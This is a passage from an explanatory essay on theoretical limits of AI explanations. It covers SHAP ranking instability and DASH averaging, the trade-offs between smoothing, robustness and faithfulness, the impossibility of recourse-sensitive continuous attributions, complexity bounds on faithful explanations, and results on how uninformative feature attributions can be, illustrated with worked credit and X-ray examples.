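Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains many models on the same task and averages each feature's importance across them. The bank keeps using its original model and takes only the explanation from the ensemble.

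Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't stop two perfectly symmetric features from flipping. Their averages will still differ by some tiny random amount, whose sign is a coin toss. Someone has to declare a tie, and Caraker and colleagues do this with a statistical test. Suppose that over 25 models the average importance is 0.40 for income and 0.38 for the debt ratio, and that the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.10 from model to model. The test statistic is

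Z = 0.02 / (0.10/√25) = 1.

Z is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, so the two features tie. If the average for income were 0.45, Z would be 3.5 and income would rank first.

Averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate to below 1% in one experiment on synthetic data and from 16–19% to 3–4% in another. The two cell-size measurements in the breast cancer data needed far more averaging. The average difference between them is only about 0.15 times its standard deviation, so by Caraker and colleagues' formula, an ensemble of M models should have a flip rate of Φ(−0.15√M), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

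| Models averaged | Flip rate measured | Flip rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 44% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 37% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 32% |
| 25 | 29.8% | 23% |
| 50 | 0% | 14% |

The zero in the last row is probably an artefact. Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so every ensemble of 50 was identical unless they sampled with replacement. By the formula, reducing the flip rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

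Averaging explanations across models also helps only if the models differ. Caraker and colleagues found that when gradient boosting uses all the rows and features for every tree, changing the seed has no effect, so all 50 of their models gave the same ranking. A bank that averaged 25 such copies would get perfectly stable explanations until it retrained on new data.

According to the preprint, a ranking must either describe a single model and be unstable, or describe an ensemble and contain ties. This leaves out explanations that report probabilities. For example, a bank could state that income ranked first in 60% of its models, which is more informative than a tie.

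### What the theorem means for a deployed model

A bank normally uses one trained model at a time. Caraker and colleagues accept that while this model is frozen, it can have a complete ranking that is faithful to it and never changes. Their theorem's stability condition requires the ranking to stay the same across other models the bank could have trained, which are irrelevant to an applicant asking why this model refused her.

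The same conflict arises when the bank retrains the model. An applicant who applies again with the same finances may then get a refusal that cites a different reason. Both notices may be true, but she has good reason to wonder whether they are. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) similarly argues that users may expect a single explanation for a prediction, so explanations that change when the input changes slightly cast doubt on all of them.

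The problem also returns when someone treats the ranking as a fact about the world. A scientist might train one model on the breast cancer data and report that cell perimeter matters more than cell area. That may be true of her model, but another training run could easily have given the opposite result, so her ranking is poor evidence about cancer.

Caraker and colleagues go too far when they extend the argument to fairness audits. They consider a lender whose model uses zip code, which can stand in for race. An auditor might find that zip code is the model's third most important feature, but after retraining it might be the eighth. They conclude that the audit result reflects the random seed and not the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute. But if the model in use relies heavily on zip code, it may be discriminating against people now, whatever another model would do. The theorem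 undermines conclusions about the lender's training procedure that rest on a single model, but not an audit of the model in use.

An averaged explanation, by contrast, describes the ensemble and may misdescribe the model in use. With DASH, the notice in the credit example would list income and debt-to-income ratio jointly as the main risk factors. That would be false if the bank's model were a lasso that had dropped the ratio, because changing the ratio alone could not affect the decision. The notice would be stable but would mislead an applicant who wanted to know what to change.

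Caraker and colleagues nevertheless count a tie as perfectly faithful because it doesn't rank the tied features. Subhash and colleagues distinguish faithfulness measures that penalise false entries from those that penalise omissions. A tie between income and the debt ratio doesn't misstate their order in model A, but it omits that order. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend reporting that model's own SHAP scores next to the average, with a warning that the order is unstable.

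The bank could also deploy the average of its 25 models. An averaged model's Shapley values are the averages of the individual models' values, so the averaged scores for any one applicant would describe the model in use. But the bank would have to run all 25 models for each application, and DASH's overall ranking might still differ from the averaged model's, because DASH averages the sizes of the scores and ignores their signs.

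Which model a notice should describe depends partly on what the notice is for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines credit notices produced by a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It argues that the choice of a faithfulness measure must be justified, and that the justification can come from what the explanation is supposed to explain, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purposes of disclosure. If the purpose is to tell an applicant why the bank refused her credit, the notice should describe the model the bank used for that decision, even if the reasons would have been different under next month's model.

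### Smoothing over nearby inputs

Explanations of a frozen model can still vary between inputs that are almost identical. Sometimes they have to. Suppose a bank's risk score is the larger of two warning signals, one from an applicant's debts and one from her missed payments:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂).

The gradient, a simple attribution method, scores each feature by how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. An applicant with signals (0.51, 0.49) gets the attribution (1, 0), because only the debt signal affects her score. A second applicant with signals (0.49, 0.51) gets (0, 1). The inputs are 0.028 apart and the attributions are 1.41 apart, so the ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed is 50.

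The attributions for the two applicants differ, but both are correct. The model switches abruptly from one signal to the other, so a faithful account of how it responds to small changes must switch too. Someone who looked only at the outputs might blame the explainer for the difference, because both applicants have a risk score of 0.51.

SmoothGrad makes gradients more stable by averaging them over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each signal, the first applicant's attribution becomes about (0.56, 0.44) and the second's about (0.44, 0.56), and the ratio falls from 50 to 5.6. However, the first applicant's high score now appears to be partly due to missed payments, although a small change in that signal would not change her score. Her new attribution is the exact gradient of a different function, the average of f over nearby inputs. SmoothGrad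 and DASH both gain stability by averaging, SmoothGrad over inputs and DASH over models, and both may describe something other than the model in use.

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) proved that combining a model with a smoothing function, or kernel, gives strictly more robust explanations when the model itself is not robust. They also proved that SmoothGrad's explanations can become less faithful as they become more robust. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four neural network architectures supported the theory, which still allows for cases where explanations become more robust without becoming less faithful.

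Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness also depends on which changes the explanation should describe. SHAP considers what happens when a signal disappears completely. With a baseline of (0, 0), it gives the first applicant

φ₁ = ½ × 0.51 + ½ × (0.51 − 0.49) = 0.265

φ₂ = ½ × 0.49 + ½ × 0 = 0.245

and the second applicant the same two scores in reverse. The ratio is exactly 1. SHAP is stable here because, over large changes, both signals matter almost equally. The smoothed gradient, which splits the credit 56 to 44, is a poor account of small changes but closer than the original gradient to SHAP's account of large ones.

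Decker and Tresp (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, also found that measures of faithfulness, robustness and sparsity (how few features an explanation uses) often conflict, as do different versions of the same measure. They developed an index of how strongly two measures conflict on a particular input, and a way to locate the parts of an attribution where the conflict is concentrated. They tested both on image classifiers. A developer who finds that smoothing made explanations less faithful should therefore check whether a second measure of faithfulness agrees.

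Developers can avoid smoothing the explanation if they make the model more robust. Tan and Tian proved that the robustness of explanations depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model also has robust explanations. Chen et al. (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, trained models so that the explanation ranks the same features highest when an attacker alters the input. The explanations became more robust and the models stayed accurate.

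This approach changes what the model does, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use. It also doesn't always make explanations more faithful. A common way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered inputs in the training data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* notes that adversarial training often makes the features learned in image classification easier for people to interpret, but can reduce the faithfulness of explanations in other domains. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that one training method improved another kind of robustness, a model's ability to cope when a shortcut stops working, but lowered the measured faithfulness of the explanations.

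### When robustness is evidence of faithfulness

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that robust interpretations should help uncover the faithful ones, and that without robustness, researchers can find several conflicting interpretations of the same behaviour. It is a position paper, with no experiments of its own to test the claim.

The argument works best when the explainer is the only thing that varies. Caraker and colleagues took one trained neural network and estimated its SHAP scores 20 times, each time with a different random sample of 50 comparison cases. The order of the two features was unstable in 11% of 435 feature pairs. The network had not changed, so all of that instability was estimation error. With 200 comparison cases, the share fell to 4%, and the scores became more stable because they were more accurate. When they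 trained 20 different networks instead, 87% of pairs were unstable. Removing that instability would mostly have hidden real differences between the networks.

An explanation should be about as sensitive to changes in the input as the model is. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test by Wiegreffe and colleagues for models that write an explanation along with their answer. The tester adds increasing amounts of noise to the inputs and checks whether the answers and explanations start to deteriorate at the same noise level. An explanation that stays stable while the answers change fails the test. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024), Manna and Sett apply the same idea to attacks that change a language model's output by slightly altering the text. They argue that a faithful explainer should respond to the alteration. Both tests can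 expose an unfaithful explanation, but passing them doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

Attacks on explanations provide some support for Lee and colleagues. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), attackers altered images to push the explanation towards a chosen target. The more faithful explanation methods required larger alterations, so faithfulness and robustness increased together to some extent. But the attackers could still manipulate those methods without people noticing, and the paper treats the two properties as distinct.

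An interpretation can also be robust on all the available data and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might detect either doctors or men. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Both interpretations hold for every training sentence, and rewording those sentences won't separate them. Lee and colleagues accept that only inputs unlike the training data can distinguish the two. Given a sentence that identifies the doctor as a woman, the neuron should be active if it detects doctors and inactive if it detects men.

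## Does making explanations useful make them less stable?

Stability can also conflict with usefulness. Someone refused a loan usually wants recourse, a change she could make to her own features to get a better decision, and an explanation that points her towards one is useful to her. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some models, no attribution method can do this for everyone and still vary smoothly from one person to the next.

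### The recourse theorem

Write f for the model, x for a person's current features and y for the features she would have after a change. Fokkema and colleagues use these definitions:

- The utility function u(x, y) measures what she gains by moving from x to y. If she wants approval from a model that approves any output of 0 or more, it is f(y). If she wants a higher credit score, it is the increase, f(y) − f(x).
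- The threshold τ is the smallest utility that would satisfy her.
- The maximum move δ is the greatest distance between x and y that she can manage, since few people can double their income in a month. Further constraints can rule out particular changes, such as becoming younger.
- An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if φ(x) points from x towards a satisfactory y within her reach, whenever there is one.
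- It is continuous if the difference between φ(x) and φ(x′) shrinks to nothing as x′ approaches x.

Recourse sensitivity is a weak condition. φ(x) only has to point in some direction that works, and its length doesn't matter. If no change within the user's reach would satisfy her, φ(x) can be anything. But it can't be zero for someone who needs recourse and could get it, because a zero vector has no direction. A counterfactual explanation also counts as an attribution here, with φ(x) as the difference between the counterfactual and x.

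Continuity is also a weak requirement. A continuous attribution can still score very badly on the ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed, and near a discontinuity that ratio has no upper limit.

The theorem covers any utility function that depends only on f(x) and f(y), as both examples do. It assumes that a dissatisfied person could become satisfied if the model's output for her changed, and that people are free to move along some straight line longer than δ. Under these conditions, there is always a continuous model f for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

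### Why the advice has to jump

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out against the background. Van Erven had tried to get a new Dutch railway card and couldn't work out why the system rejected his picture.

Let x be the brightness of the person minus the brightness of the background, and let the model measure contrast as f(x) = x². Suppose a user has to raise the contrast by 1 and can change x by at most 2. If she moves as far right as she can, making herself lighter relative to the background, she gains

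(x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4,

which is at least 1 when x ≥ −3/4. If she moves left, she gains

(x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x,

which is at least 1 when x ≤ 3/4. So below −3/4 only moving left works, above 3/4 only moving right works, and in between she can do either.

A recourse-sensitive attribution is therefore negative at x = −1 and positive at x = 1. If it is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere between −3/4 and 3/4. A user at that point has two good options, but an attribution of zero doesn't direct her to either of them.

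SmoothGrad gives this model the attribution 2x. This attribution is continuous, but it is zero at x = 0, where a user could raise the contrast by 4 by moving in either direction. In a small experiment with 53 versions of a user icon, Fokkema and colleagues show a rejected picture for which LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave every pixel the same score. Making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount doesn't change the contrast.

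The conflict arises because some users can gain enough by moving either left or right. If the maximum move were 0.5 instead of 2, moving left would work only below −3/4 and moving right only above 3/4. Nobody in between could gain enough by moving, so the attribution could pass through zero there without depriving any user of useful guidance.

The same conflict occurs in two dimensions. Suppose a model refuses everyone less than 1 from the origin and approves everyone else. The shortest way to approval is then straight outwards, so a person at (0.01, 0) should move 0.99 to the right and a person at (−0.01, 0) should move 0.99 to the left. Both recommendations are correct, and the model gives both people the same output. But the inputs are 0.02 apart while the attributions are 1.98 apart, a ratio of 99, and this ratio grows without limit as the two people get closer to the origin.

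Fokkema and colleagues show that when δ, the distance a person can move, is at least 1 but less than 2, no other recourse-sensitive attribution can avoid a jump in this model. If δ is less than 1, people at the centre can't get out of the circle, so the advice they receive doesn't matter. If δ is more than 2, everyone inside the circle can get out in any direction, so an explanation could send them all the same way.

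### How many people are near a jump

In the circle, the nearest counterfactual jumps only at the centre, and hardly anyone will be exactly there. More generally, when the goal is a preferred class and every change is allowed, the inputs with more than one nearest counterfactual have measure zero, meaning they take up no area or volume. Fokkema and colleagues still warn against ignoring these inputs, because everyone close to one has a near neighbour who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases that could be every user.

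In a hypothetical loan example, a bank gives each applicant an income score and a repayment score, both between 0 and 1, and approves anyone who reaches 1 on either. The shortest route to approval is to raise the higher score, so the advice about which score to raise switches where the two are equal. If applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of scores, about 14% of them are within 0.05 of the line of equal scores, even though the line itself has no area.

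The bank could give applicants near the line the more stable advice to raise both scores. An applicant at (0.5, 0.5) would then have to move 0.71 instead of 0.5, and some people can manage only the shorter move.

Fokkema and colleagues expect conflicts in most non-trivial models, including neural networks, decision trees and linear models with an added squared feature. This is a reasonable guess because their examples are so simple, but they don't measure how many real applicants are affected. When the two properties conflict, they think recourse should come first, since it is the purpose of the explanation.

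### When both properties hold

Linear models avoid the conflict when the goal is approval. Suppose a bank approves an applicant if 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is at least 1. An applicant whose total is 0.70 is advised to raise x₁ by 0.18 and x₂ by 0.24, and one whose total is 0.69 is advised to raise them by 0.186 and 0.248. Every refused applicant should move in the same direction, and only the distance differs.

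Fokkema and colleagues prove a more general result for a continuous model when every change is allowed. If the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that any mixture of two approved inputs is also approved, the nearest counterfactual is both recourse sensitive and continuous. By a standard result in geometry, the ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then never exceeds 1. The bank with two scores fails the condition, because it approves (1, 0) and (0, 1) but refuses the mixture (0.5, 0.5). Few complex models are likely to have a convex set of approved inputs.

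Fokkema and colleagues also extend the result to other goals, and one of their examples shows that explanations can be formally continuous and still give similar people very different advice. The model is f(x) = e^(b‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre, and each user wants to double her output. The best advice is again to move straight outwards. They exclude the centre from the possible inputs, so the advice is continuous at every remaining input, but people on opposite sides of the centre still get opposite advice. With b = 1, two people 0.02 apart across the centre get attributions 1.39 apart, a ratio of about 69.

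Sometimes the explanation can use a more abstract feature. In the picture example, "increase the contrast with the background" is correct for every rejected picture, whether the person is lighter or darker than the background, and the user decides how to do it. This works if the decision depends in a simple way on a quantity that people understand, which is true of contrast but not of most things a neural network computes.

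### Giving people all the options

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest replacing the single attribution with the set of all, or at least many, directions that provide recourse. This seems the most promising way around the theorem, because an explanation that includes both options doesn't have to switch between them.

Two of the bank's applicants have income and repayment scores of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). If the bank gives each applicant only the nearest counterfactual, it tells the first to raise her income score by 0.49 and the second to raise her repayment score by 0.49. These attributions are 0.69 apart, although the applicants are only 0.028 apart. If the bank gives both options, the two explanations are almost the same: "raise income by 0.49 or repayment by 0.51" for the first applicant and "raise income by 0.51 or repayment by 0.49" for the second.

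A list can also be more useful. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that advice should be feasible within each person's own constraints, but a bank often doesn't know those constraints. An applicant who can't work longer hours because she looks after a parent may still be able to pay off a debt.

The set can still change abruptly at its edges. In the contrast example, a user just below x = −3/4 has one option, to move left, and a user just above it has two. But the new option doesn't replace the old one, so both users can still follow the advice to move left.

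Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, show that if a list includes every counterfactual at most ε farther away than the nearest one, a person's old nearest counterfactual stays on the list when her features change by less than ε/2. Her distance to any counterfactual then changes by less than ε/2, so the old nearest one ends up less than ε farther away than the new nearest one.

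Options at the edge have no such protection. With ε = 0.1, an applicant at (0.55, 0.45) sees both options, because raising her repayment score would take exactly 0.1 more than raising her income score. At (0.551, 0.449) the repayment option disappears.

The complete list is also infinite when features are continuous. Leofante and Potyka therefore select a few options that differ from one another. Their method finds examples in the data that are near the applicant and that the model would approve, discards those that lie in much the same direction as a closer one, then searches between the applicant and each remaining example for the point where the decision changes. They allowed at most five options to limit users' mental effort, but they didn't test the lists with users.

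They compared their method with DiCE, a widely used way of generating varied counterfactuals, by adding random noise to an input and generating the list again. On a diabetes dataset, their lists changed by 0.24 on average and DiCE's by 0.38, using a measure based on the option that moved farthest. But their options were about half as far from the original input, at 0.52 against 1.06, and options closer to the input have less room to move. As a share of that distance, their lists changed more than DiCE's, by 46% against 36%. They also changed more by this measure on the two other datasets in the main comparison, so the experiment is weaker evidence for stability than it appears. Their options were easier to act on, however.

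A varied list of explanations isn't necessarily stable. According to *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023), such a list can be inconsistent between inputs that are nearly or exactly the same. A method that starts its search from random points may find different options each time.

Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, define a probability distribution over an applicant's options. They estimate the probability of each kind of approved application and multiply it by a factor that falls with the size of the change and the number of features it involves. If the penalty is for size only, with strength λ, the factor for applicant x and option y is exp(−λ‖y − x‖). Before the method removes options that are impossible for each applicant, the probability of any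 option then differs by a factor of at most e^(2λh) between two applicants a distance h apart. With λ = 5 and h = 0.02, that is a difference of at most about 22%. Sabu and colleagues don't claim this stability, but it follows from their formula. It doesn't extend to the short list an applicant sees, because the method draws random samples, groups similar ones and shows one option from each group.

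### Does the theorem apply to an overseer?

In the theorem, an attribution is a direction in which to change the input. Fokkema's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical foundations of explainable AI and advances in bandit optimisation* (2026), describes this as one interpretation of "importance", a term that is often ambiguous. SHAP measures importance differently, so it can fail to provide recourse and still be useful for another purpose.

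The utility functions in the theorem depend only on the model's outputs, f(x) and f(y). Whether an output is wrong also depends on the correct answer, so no such function can describe the goal of an overseer who is looking for errors.

The idea behind the proof doesn't transfer easily either. In the contrast example, the advice fails at zero because halfway between advice to go left and advice to go right is advice to stay put. An overseer, however, can often use an intermediate explanation. If it gives debts and missed payments about equal weight, she can check both. If she has time for only one check, the better choice may differ between two similar cases, but the two checks are then about equally valuable, so she loses little by choosing either.

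An auditor might test whether a lender relies on zip code, for example, by looking for a change to the input that reverses the output. That task fits the theorem's definitions, but the auditor can try many changes and doesn't need to find similar changes for similar applicants.

Later work on recourse has mostly found further difficulties for the affected person. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) proves a separate impossibility result for cases where the data don't show which features influence which. Suppose an applicant can change only feature A, and the decision depends on feature B. Changing A may help her if A influences B, but not if B influences A. Since the data don't show which is true, no advice is certain to work.

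Recourse can also fail when many people use it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that if many applicants follow the advice, the bank's data change, and a model refitted to those data may no longer approve those applicants. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) conclude in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that recourse as currently conceived is not reliably beneficial. An explanation can therefore satisfy recourse sensitivity without leaving people better off.

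Overseers face a different limit, unrelated to stability. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* shows that some attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including whether it relies on a spurious feature. The result applies to additive methods that are also linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. It requires the class of models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

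## Can a short explanation be faithful to a complex model and still tell the reader something?

The conflicts with stability and recourse concern rankings and attributions, but Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on any explanation made of characters. Four conditions cannot all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can understand its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful.

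### The four-way limit

Suzuki and Wang give each condition a mathematical form:

- **Performance.** If the model gives the correct output y a probability of Q(y|x) for the input x, its perplexity is 1/Q(y|x). The logarithm, −log₂ Q(y|x), measures in bits how improbable the model considered the correct output. Good models have low perplexity.
- **Complexity.** The Kolmogorov complexity C(y|x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y from x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A long list of random digits has high complexity, because no program is much shorter than the list.
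- **Complete faithfulness.** An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.
- **Interpretability.** Nobody has a good formula for this, so they use a necessary condition: the explanation must be short enough to read. Its length |e| is the number of characters, and each character takes up to L bits (7 for plain English text).

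For one input, the theorem is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where the constant c doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. Averaged over many inputs, the log perplexity plus the length of the explanation is at least the complexity of the correct outputs, up to terms of logarithmic order.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program. A computer can recover the model's probabilities from a completely faithful explanation. Given those probabilities, a standard code can specify the correct output y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and these bits are enough to produce y, so together they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. The logarithmic term in the bound accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

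Suppose someone asks a company's chatbot for the staff directory, which contains 1,000 random seven-digit phone numbers. Each number holds log₂ 10⁷ ≈ 23.25 bits, so the complexity of the correct answer is about 23,250 bits. Ignoring c, the inequality gives these minimum lengths:

| What the model has memorised | Log perplexity (bits) | Shortest possible faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 numbers | 0 | about 3,320 characters |
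| 500 numbers | about 11,630 | about 1,660 characters |
| None | about 23,250 | no minimum |

A model that has learned nothing can be explained in one sentence, "every list of numbers is equally likely". An explanation of a better model has to include what that model has learned.

Even the longest of these explanations, however, would take only about three minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the average speed Suzuki and Wang cite. A program can always print the output y directly, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. For a single input, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output.

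An explanation of the whole model has a much higher minimum length because it has to work for every input. The same theorem applies if we treat many prompts as a single long input. If the chatbot has memorised 100 such directories, the minimum rises to about 332,000 characters, or five hours of reading.

The model's weights, which are also completely faithful, would take far longer to read. A language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights takes up 56 billion bits, and Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion a year. A much shorter faithful explanation might exist. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can check how complex real language tasks are. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that they are complex enough to rule out such an explanation, pointing out that programs didn't generate text well until they became very large.

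How much the inequality requires of an explanation also depends on the kind of complexity in the output. If a user asks for a poem, much of the result is free choice, so even an ideal model gives any particular poem a tiny probability. The high perplexity accounts for most of the complexity, and the inequality requires little of the explanation. It requires most when the correct output contains a lot of information and little choice, as the directory does.

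For a classifier with two labels, the limit on a single explanation is practically zero. This definition of faithfulness concerns only what the model outputs, so "Disease, with probability 0.97" is a completely faithful explanation of one X-ray prediction, even though it doesn't mention the marker that the classifier relied on. Suzuki and Wang note that if the model's internal states are counted as part of the output, the theorem covers explanations of those as well.

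The constant c also depends on the program that interprets the explanation. If that program already contains the directory, "the model has memorised the directory" is a sufficient explanation, and c is so negative that the inequality imposes almost no constraint. A short explanation can convey more to a reader who already knows a lot.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. The alternative is to deploy a simpler model and accept worse performance. Their theorem doesn't limit how close to complete a short explanation can come, and they leave that question to future work.

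### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a second function g that imitates the model f, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's complexity gap theorem is that if g is significantly simpler than f, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g.

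Rao uses this framework to argue that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. He suggests that some current proposals implicitly require something impossible.

The gap theorem can't support that on its own, because one differing input may be negligible. A simple rule for the X-ray classifier is "marker A means disease, marker B means healthy". If the rule disagrees with the classifier only when a marker is smudged, in one scan out of 100,000, it satisfies the theorem but still almost always matches the classifier. Rao also gives a lower bound on the largest error across all inputs. For a classifier this bound is one wrong label, but for a model that outputs a probability it is zero, because two probabilities can be arbitrarily close.

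Two further results are meant to show that the error can be large. The first concerns a random function, which assigns "yes" or "no" to every possible input by coin toss. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation that lists 90% of the table and guesses the rest is wrong for only about 5%. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. A random function is also a poor stand-in for a trained model, because its outputs have no pattern that would help predict new cases.

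The second result concerns models whose output changes at a limited rate. One can approximate such a model by dividing the inputs into small cells and listing one output per cell. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the explanation may be wrong by 0.1. A model with two features then needs 64 cells, and one with ten needs about 1.1 trillion. That many cells are enough for any model of this kind, but a particular model may have a much shorter explanation. For example, f(x) = x₁ has an exact one-line explanation, however many other features it ignores. Rao states a minimum error for every model of this kind, but f is a counterexample.

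A short text cannot reproduce a complex model exactly, even if a regulator requires it to, but few people want one that does. An applicant wants the reasons for one decision, and Rao himself argues that explanations of a limited region can be accurate there and much simpler than explanations of the whole model.

### True explanations that carry no information

An explanation can also be true but uninformative. Suppose a bank writes to an applicant, "The model refused your application because your score was below the threshold." This is correct, and it stays the same when the bank retrains the model. But it would be equally correct for any model that refused her, so she doesn't learn why this one did.

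Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this complaint into a definition. They start with all the functions that the model might be, given what the reader already knows. The prediction rules out functions that give a different output for this input. The explanation then rules out those that would have received a different explanation, but the bank's sentence doesn't rule out any functions.

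The two-feature models introduced earlier show how a better explanation narrows down what the model could be. There are 16 functions that take two binary features and output 0 or 1. If a reader knows that the output at (1, 1) is 1, eight remain. If she then learns that the Shapley values are (½, ½), with a baseline of (0, 0), only "or" and "and" remain. The explanation rules out six of the eight possibilities, though it doesn't identify the model.

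Counting doesn't work for infinite sets, so Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels:

Rad(F) = E[max (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)].

Here the labels σᵢ are +1 or −1 at random, and the maximum is over all functions g in the set F. An explanation is informative if it rules out functions and those that remain have a lower Rademacher complexity than the set had before.

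Many common explanations fail this test. If the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one input is not informative. Suppose the gradient with respect to debt is zero. The score might be flat only within a cent of the applicant's current debt and fall steeply beyond it. We can bend almost any smooth function in a tiny region around the applicant to give it the required output and gradient there. The functions consistent with the explanation can therefore still match random labels everywhere else.

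A counterfactual explanation gives the model's output at one additional input, but if the model could be any differentiable function, it could still have almost any outputs elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, because SHAP scores depend on averages over many inputs, and a tree with enough branches can have different outputs for particular inputs while keeping those averages the same.

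Günther and colleagues prove that explanations become informative when the reader knows that the model is simple or changes slowly:

- Gradients are informative if the model's slopes and curvature are low. If the slope for debt changes by at most 2 per unit, a gradient of zero guarantees that changing debt by 0.1 moves the score by at most ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01.
- Counterfactuals are informative if the output changes at a limited rate. If that rate is at most 0.5 per unit and the counterfactual scores 0.1 above the threshold, the model approves every application within 0.2 of it.
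- SHAP is informative for decision trees with few levels.

The developer can also add to the explanation, for instance by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. A bank that shows a rejected applicant an example of a successful application tells her much more if it also guarantees that no application closer to hers would succeed.

Günther and colleagues call current local explanations meaningless unless the developer provides some such assurance, and doubt that these explanations could satisfy the EU's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Their proofs don't justify the word "meaningless". If an applicant with $15,000 of debt learns that the bank would approve her if she owed $11,000, she has a true answer she can act on. She doesn't know what the model would do if she owed $10,999, and under this definition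 she has learned nothing informative about the model, but she may not need to know anything else about it.

### Guessing a model's behaviour from its attributions

The assurances matter most when a reader uses an attribution to infer something it doesn't directly show. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* treats this inference as a hypothesis test. For example, a reader may want to know whether a model's output changes when a watermark on an X-ray becomes slightly brighter or darker. Her null hypothesis is that it doesn't, and she must decide whether to reject it when the attribution is all she knows about the model.

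Her test has two success rates. The specificity is the probability that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the model does react to the watermark. Each rate refers to the model on which her test does worst. If she ignores the attribution and tosses a coin, both are 50%. The theorem is that with certain attribution methods, whatever rule she uses,

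specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which is no better than guessing.

The theorem covers the additive, linear methods mentioned earlier, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Günther and colleagues summarise the result as showing that feature attributions often fail, but the theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients or LIME.

Four models with a single feature, the brightness of the watermark, show why it holds. The scan's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. With one feature, an additive attribution must equal the model's output on the scan minus its output at the baseline.

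| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Attribution at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Near the scan, models A and C don't react to brightness and models B and D do. But A and B have the same attribution, as do C and D. If the reader rejects the null hypothesis with probability h when she sees a score of 0, she is right about A with probability 1 − h and about B with probability h, which add up to 1 for any h.

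The attribution has to account for the difference between the scan and the baseline, so it depends on what the model does far from the scan. Changing the model there can produce any score without altering its behaviour near the scan. The theorem requires a set of models flexible enough to allow such changes and a baseline that includes inputs outside the neighbourhood. It does not hold for linear models, where these attributions answer the question correctly. It applies at any input, whereas the recourse theorem depends on inputs where the advice has to switch.

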